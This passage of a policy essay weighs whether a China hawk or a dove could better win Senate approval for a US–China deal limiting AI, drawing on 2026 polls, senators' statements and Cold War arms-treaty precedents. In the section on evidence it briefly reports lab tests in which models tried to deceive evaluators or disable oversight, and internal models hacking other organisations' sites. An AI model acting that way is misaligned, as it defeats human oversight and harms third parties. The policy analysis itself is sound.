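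Respondents no longer agree when a poll does mention that slowing down could mean falling behind. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarised a Politico Poll in September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. This looks much like the starting point in the example, where many people are persuaded of the danger but far fewer trust China enough to slow down.

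Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, though these voters may not support a treaty banning it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but this also concerns domestic rules.

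The most favourable figure for a deal with China comes from *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, an article by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. It cites a poll in which 77% supported and 9% opposed Trump making a deal with China to ensure that terrorists "can’t use AI to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons". Almost nobody wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so the result is weak evidence of public support for a deal that would slow American companies.

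Voters may be less preoccupied with China than politicians are. In the AP-NORC survey reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same of competing with China. But the Politico result suggests that people can rate a goal as secondary and still resent losing it.

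Neither party has a strong reputation on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead. A future president would have to earn a personal reputation on AI. None of these results comes from comparing the same deal under different presidents, so we can't tell from them how large a hawk's advantage would be.

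### Four kinds of president

A China hawk who opposes AI restrictions comes closest to the Nixon of legend. This president would be credible on both the danger of AI and the terms of a deal, and would have to concede little to other hawks for their support. It would be hard to get such a president to propose limits, though an accident or a belief that the US lead was about to disappear might do it. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that an AI safety protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). But the same lead gives a president who wants to win the race a reason to continue it.

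Beall's proposal suggests what such a hawk might accept. He went to Beijing as a sceptic and came back arguing for a "competition floor". The United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint on models and chips above the floor, while the two governments would coordinate below it on the weaponisation of AI and on "runaway AI" that escapes human control. That coordination could include an incident hotline or a ban on certain dangerous uses, but not a general pause, so a hawk of this kind could probably sell narrow limits without wanting to sell broad ones.

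A China hawk who favours AI restrictions would resemble Reagan, and Harris explains why such a person might want a treaty. If Washington keeps powerful models off the market while it tests them, China may catch up, so the United States needs either an enforceable treaty or a campaign to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's AI industry. Harris thinks verification would be "very hard", and a president who agreed might choose disruption. The hawk's supporters would probably demand tighter export controls, which the president would want anyway, much as Nixon wanted the Trident submarine. The president would find it harder to sell a treaty to Beijing than to these supporters.

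A president with hawkish credentials on China may come from the Democrats as easily as from the Republicans. Truthdig's *Democrats Against Detente*, a left-wing critique, criticizes most of the party's leaders for keeping Biden's hawkish line on China. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former CIA analyst, is one example. A Democrat with her record would have less of a credibility gap on China than the party label suggests. Republican senators would still have a partisan reason to withhold their votes, so she would probably have to make more concessions to win them than a Republican with the same views.

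Trump has moved some way towards the third combination, a China dove who opposes AI restrictions. Hawks had hoped he would resume the pressure of his first term, but The Wire China reported that weaker chip controls and other concessions had disappointed them. In September 2026 he dismissed AI's dangers as a "hoax". His position is not fixed, though. On 20 November he said that he and Xi "agree that we’re going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. If he proposed real limits, people would be more likely to doubt that the terms were good than that AI is dangerous. "He wants that deal so bad that he can taste it", Slotkin said in May. Jeff Sessions had made almost the same complaint about Obama and New START.

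To answer Republican hawks' doubts, Trump would have to give up some freedom to bargain, for example by letting Congress set the rules on chip sales. He might also have to exclude Taiwan from the talks, because he has called an undelivered arms package for the island "a significant bargaining chip". But if Wright is correct that the hawks are afraid of him, he could make fewer concessions to them than he would otherwise need to.

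A China dove who favours AI restrictions would be the most eager to negotiate. Sanders's proposal shows how far such a president might go. Public concern about AI would help, but this president would have the least credibility on China and so, on the reasoning behind the ratification premium, would have to offer the most to win the Senate's consent.

### Evidence that presidents do not control

Presidents knew much about nuclear weapons that most senators and voters did not, but companies, their employees and outside evaluators publish much of the evidence on AI. Beall notes that American laboratories release the results of tests in which their models try to deceive evaluators or disable oversight. According to the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites.

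Employees of the leading Western AI laboratories have also asked for help in slowing down. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a statement in which some 1,337 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google. Calvert's argument about biased advisers applies to these signatories, because companies that profit from AI have a reason to play down its dangers. A suspicious senator might reply that the leading companies would also profit from a pause that kept their competitors behind.

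Republicans' reaction to Trump's "hoax" remark shows that public evidence of AI's dangers can lead lawmakers to doubt a president from their own party. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's a real thing", said Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who suggested that Trump's advisers look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. Goldfien's point that well-informed people learn little from a hawk's support therefore applies more to AI's dangers than it did to Soviet missiles, and a reputation for opposing restrictions should be less useful to a president trying to sell AI limits.

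The government may know less about AI models than the companies do. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, said that Anthropic used its powerful Mythos model internally for about a month before Washington knew of it. Trump's executive order in June set up voluntary government testing and early access to some models, which could restore part of the president's information advantage. Intelligence agencies remain the main source on whether China would comply, and senators outside the relevant committees still have to take someone's word for it. This is another reason to expect toughness towards China to matter more than a record of opposing AI rules.

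### What a dove could offer

Carter and Obama won support for their treaties by backing weapons or laboratories that the treaties did not limit. A president seeking support for AI limits would find it much harder to offer a concession that did not undermine the deal. More military AI would appeal to hawks, but the research might produce the capabilities that the deal was meant to prevent. More computing power would be an even worse concession, because the same data centres can train almost any kind of model.

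Tighter export controls would not speed up American AI, and hawks already want them. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends combining a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure on export controls". But the controls are what Beijing most wants removed, and Beall's Chinese contacts raised them before anything else. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, while China sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz could assume that Moscow would ignore the favours Carter offered to hawks, but an American president could not assume that Beijing would ignore tighter chip controls.

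A threat might work better than a permanent restriction. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A president could turn this threat into a concession to hawks by backing a law that would automatically impose severe chip controls if inspectors caught China cheating. Hawks would get a guarantee, and China would lose nothing if it complied. However, the law would need a clear test for cheating, and Beijing might not trust Congress to leave the law unchanged.

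Defending water systems, power grids and other infrastructure against hackers is a more promising concession. Wright describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-affiliated group, has broken into the networks that run these systems and is ready to do damage in a war. Protecting them would address a threat that hawks care about without depriving China of anything it could openly claim. Brundage and Werner suggest that the government pay to fix flaws in widely used open-source software, which would help other countries too. Some of the work might need very capable models, so the deal would have to specify who could use them and for what.

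Conventional forces are the closest equivalent to what Carter offered in 1979. China hawks worry about Taiwan, and Wright quotes a former CIA analyst who thinks the United States clearly leads China only in submarines and undersea warfare. More submarines, ammunition and hardened bases would address that fear without requiring anyone to train a larger AI model. Beijing would dislike them, but it has lived with American military spending for decades. A drone programme would be a poor choice because the most useful drones rely increasingly on AI.

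### Votes and endorsers after the midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats took nine Republican seats in the Senate, the most in almost 70 years (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). Before the election, Republicans held 53 seats to the Democrats' 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026). The Democratic caucus will have 56 when the new Congress meets in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026).

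If every Democrat voted for an AI treaty, it would need 11 of the remaining 44 Republicans. In the old Senate, it would have needed 20 of 53. A third of Republicans voted for New START, and if the same share voted for an AI treaty now, it would get 14 or 15 Republican votes, enough for approval. If only 7% did, as with the test ban in 1999, it would get three. These numbers slightly overstate a dovish president's chances, because some of the Republicans most likely to support a treaty are no longer among the 44. Democrats won the Maine seat of Susan Collins, who voted for New START, and the North Carolina seat that Tillis is leaving. Another third of the Senate will face election in 2028, before the next president takes office.

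A dovish administration would benefit most from the endorsement of a China hawk who already fears AI. Josh Hawley, a critic of Beijing who co-wrote the bill on testing advanced AI, is the obvious candidate. John Kennedy of Louisiana, who has spoken of a "Terminator risk", and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, who called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", might also be persuaded. Both were talking about AI's dangers, and their remarks don't commit them to supporting a deal with Xi.

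James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican on the Intelligence Committee, has gone further on diplomacy. In May he told Semafor that the two countries needed a dialogue on parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement". But he was supporting Trump's talks, and might be less supportive if a Democrat were running them. An endorsement from Tom Cotton or Roger Wicker, who have pressed for tighter control of chips, would reassure colleagues more than any of these, but would surely be harder to get.

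A Republican president accused of being soft on China might need Democratic endorsements, which Nixon and Reagan hardly needed. Chris Coons of Delaware has argued against letting China have advanced chips, and he and Jack Reed of Rhode Island planned a bill in June to restrict military uses of AI. Slotkin had just introduced one to stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. All three are wary of Beijing and favour some restrictions on AI, so other Democrats would take their support as a sign that Trump had not given too much away.

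### The cost of waiting

No election can replace Trump before January 2029, and the winner then might not be a China hawk who wants AI limits. AI negotiators may not be able to wait as long as nuclear negotiators could. Clark's signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. In June, *Transformer* made a similar point about domestic law, warning that holding out for a Democratic Congress to pass a better AI bill could lose a lot of time. Five months later the Democrats won the Senate, but Trump can still veto their bills.

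Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dovish president has a 25% chance of getting a deal approved, while a hawk four years later would have a 60% chance but would want a deal only half the time. If nothing else changed, waiting would be slightly better, with a 30% chance of a deal (0.6 × 0.5). But if each year brings a 20% chance that AI advances too far for the deal to work, the chance that it would still work after four years is 41% (0.8⁴). Waiting then gives only a 12% chance of a deal that works. Even a 5% yearly risk would make the dove's attempt the better choice.

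One attempt can follow the other, though the calculation treats them as alternatives. A dove can fail and leave a draft for a hawk to finish, as Ford left one for Carter. But a failure can also discredit the whole idea of limits. After SALT II stalled, the US signed no new arms treaty with Moscow for eight years.

Delay could also reduce American leverage. *The AI Deal of the Century* (RealClearWire, 2025) argued for a Trump deal against superintelligence on the grounds that the US can deny China the necessary chips. That power shrinks as China learns to make its own, and in May the Commerce Department thought a leading Chinese model was only about eight months behind. Some of the work on limits can start under any president. Brundage and Werner propose developing ways to verify commitments by tracking computing power, and suggest learning from the Cold War's joint nuclear verification tests.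 Better verification would also make a hawkish reputation less necessary for the next president.

### Whether a hawk's deal would outlast the hawk

Nixon's opening to China survived because Carter wanted to continue it. It is less certain that Trump's successors would continue a deal with Xi. If Republican hawks are quiet mainly because they fear Trump, they will have little reason to stay quiet after he leaves. Members of Congress in both parties are also more hawkish on China than the White House, according to *The Big Picture*, an assessment by the consultancy The Asia Group.

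A Democratic successor would probably object much more to chip sales than to limits on AI. Many Democrats want such limits, and the party has spent 2026 attacking Trump for selling chips to China. The most fragile deal would therefore be a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington eases export controls in return for Chinese promises. A Democrat could call the chip sales a gift to Beijing and cancel them, and China would then have no reason to keep its promises. Limits that didn't change the export controls would be easier for a new president of either party to keep.

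Whether an agreement lasts also depends on who signs it. If a real China hawk signed, later hawks would have little to attack, as Melnick and Smith's model implies. An agreement based on Trump's friendship with Xi would lose that support when either man left office. Senate approval would help by putting at least 67 senators on record in favor, but a later president could still withdraw, as Trump did from the INF Treaty.

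AI limits would also be quicker to reverse than Reagan's treaty, which eliminated missiles that would have taken years to rebuild. American and Chinese companies that paused AI development would still have their chips, their data and most of their researchers, and could probably resume training within weeks of a president announcing withdrawal.
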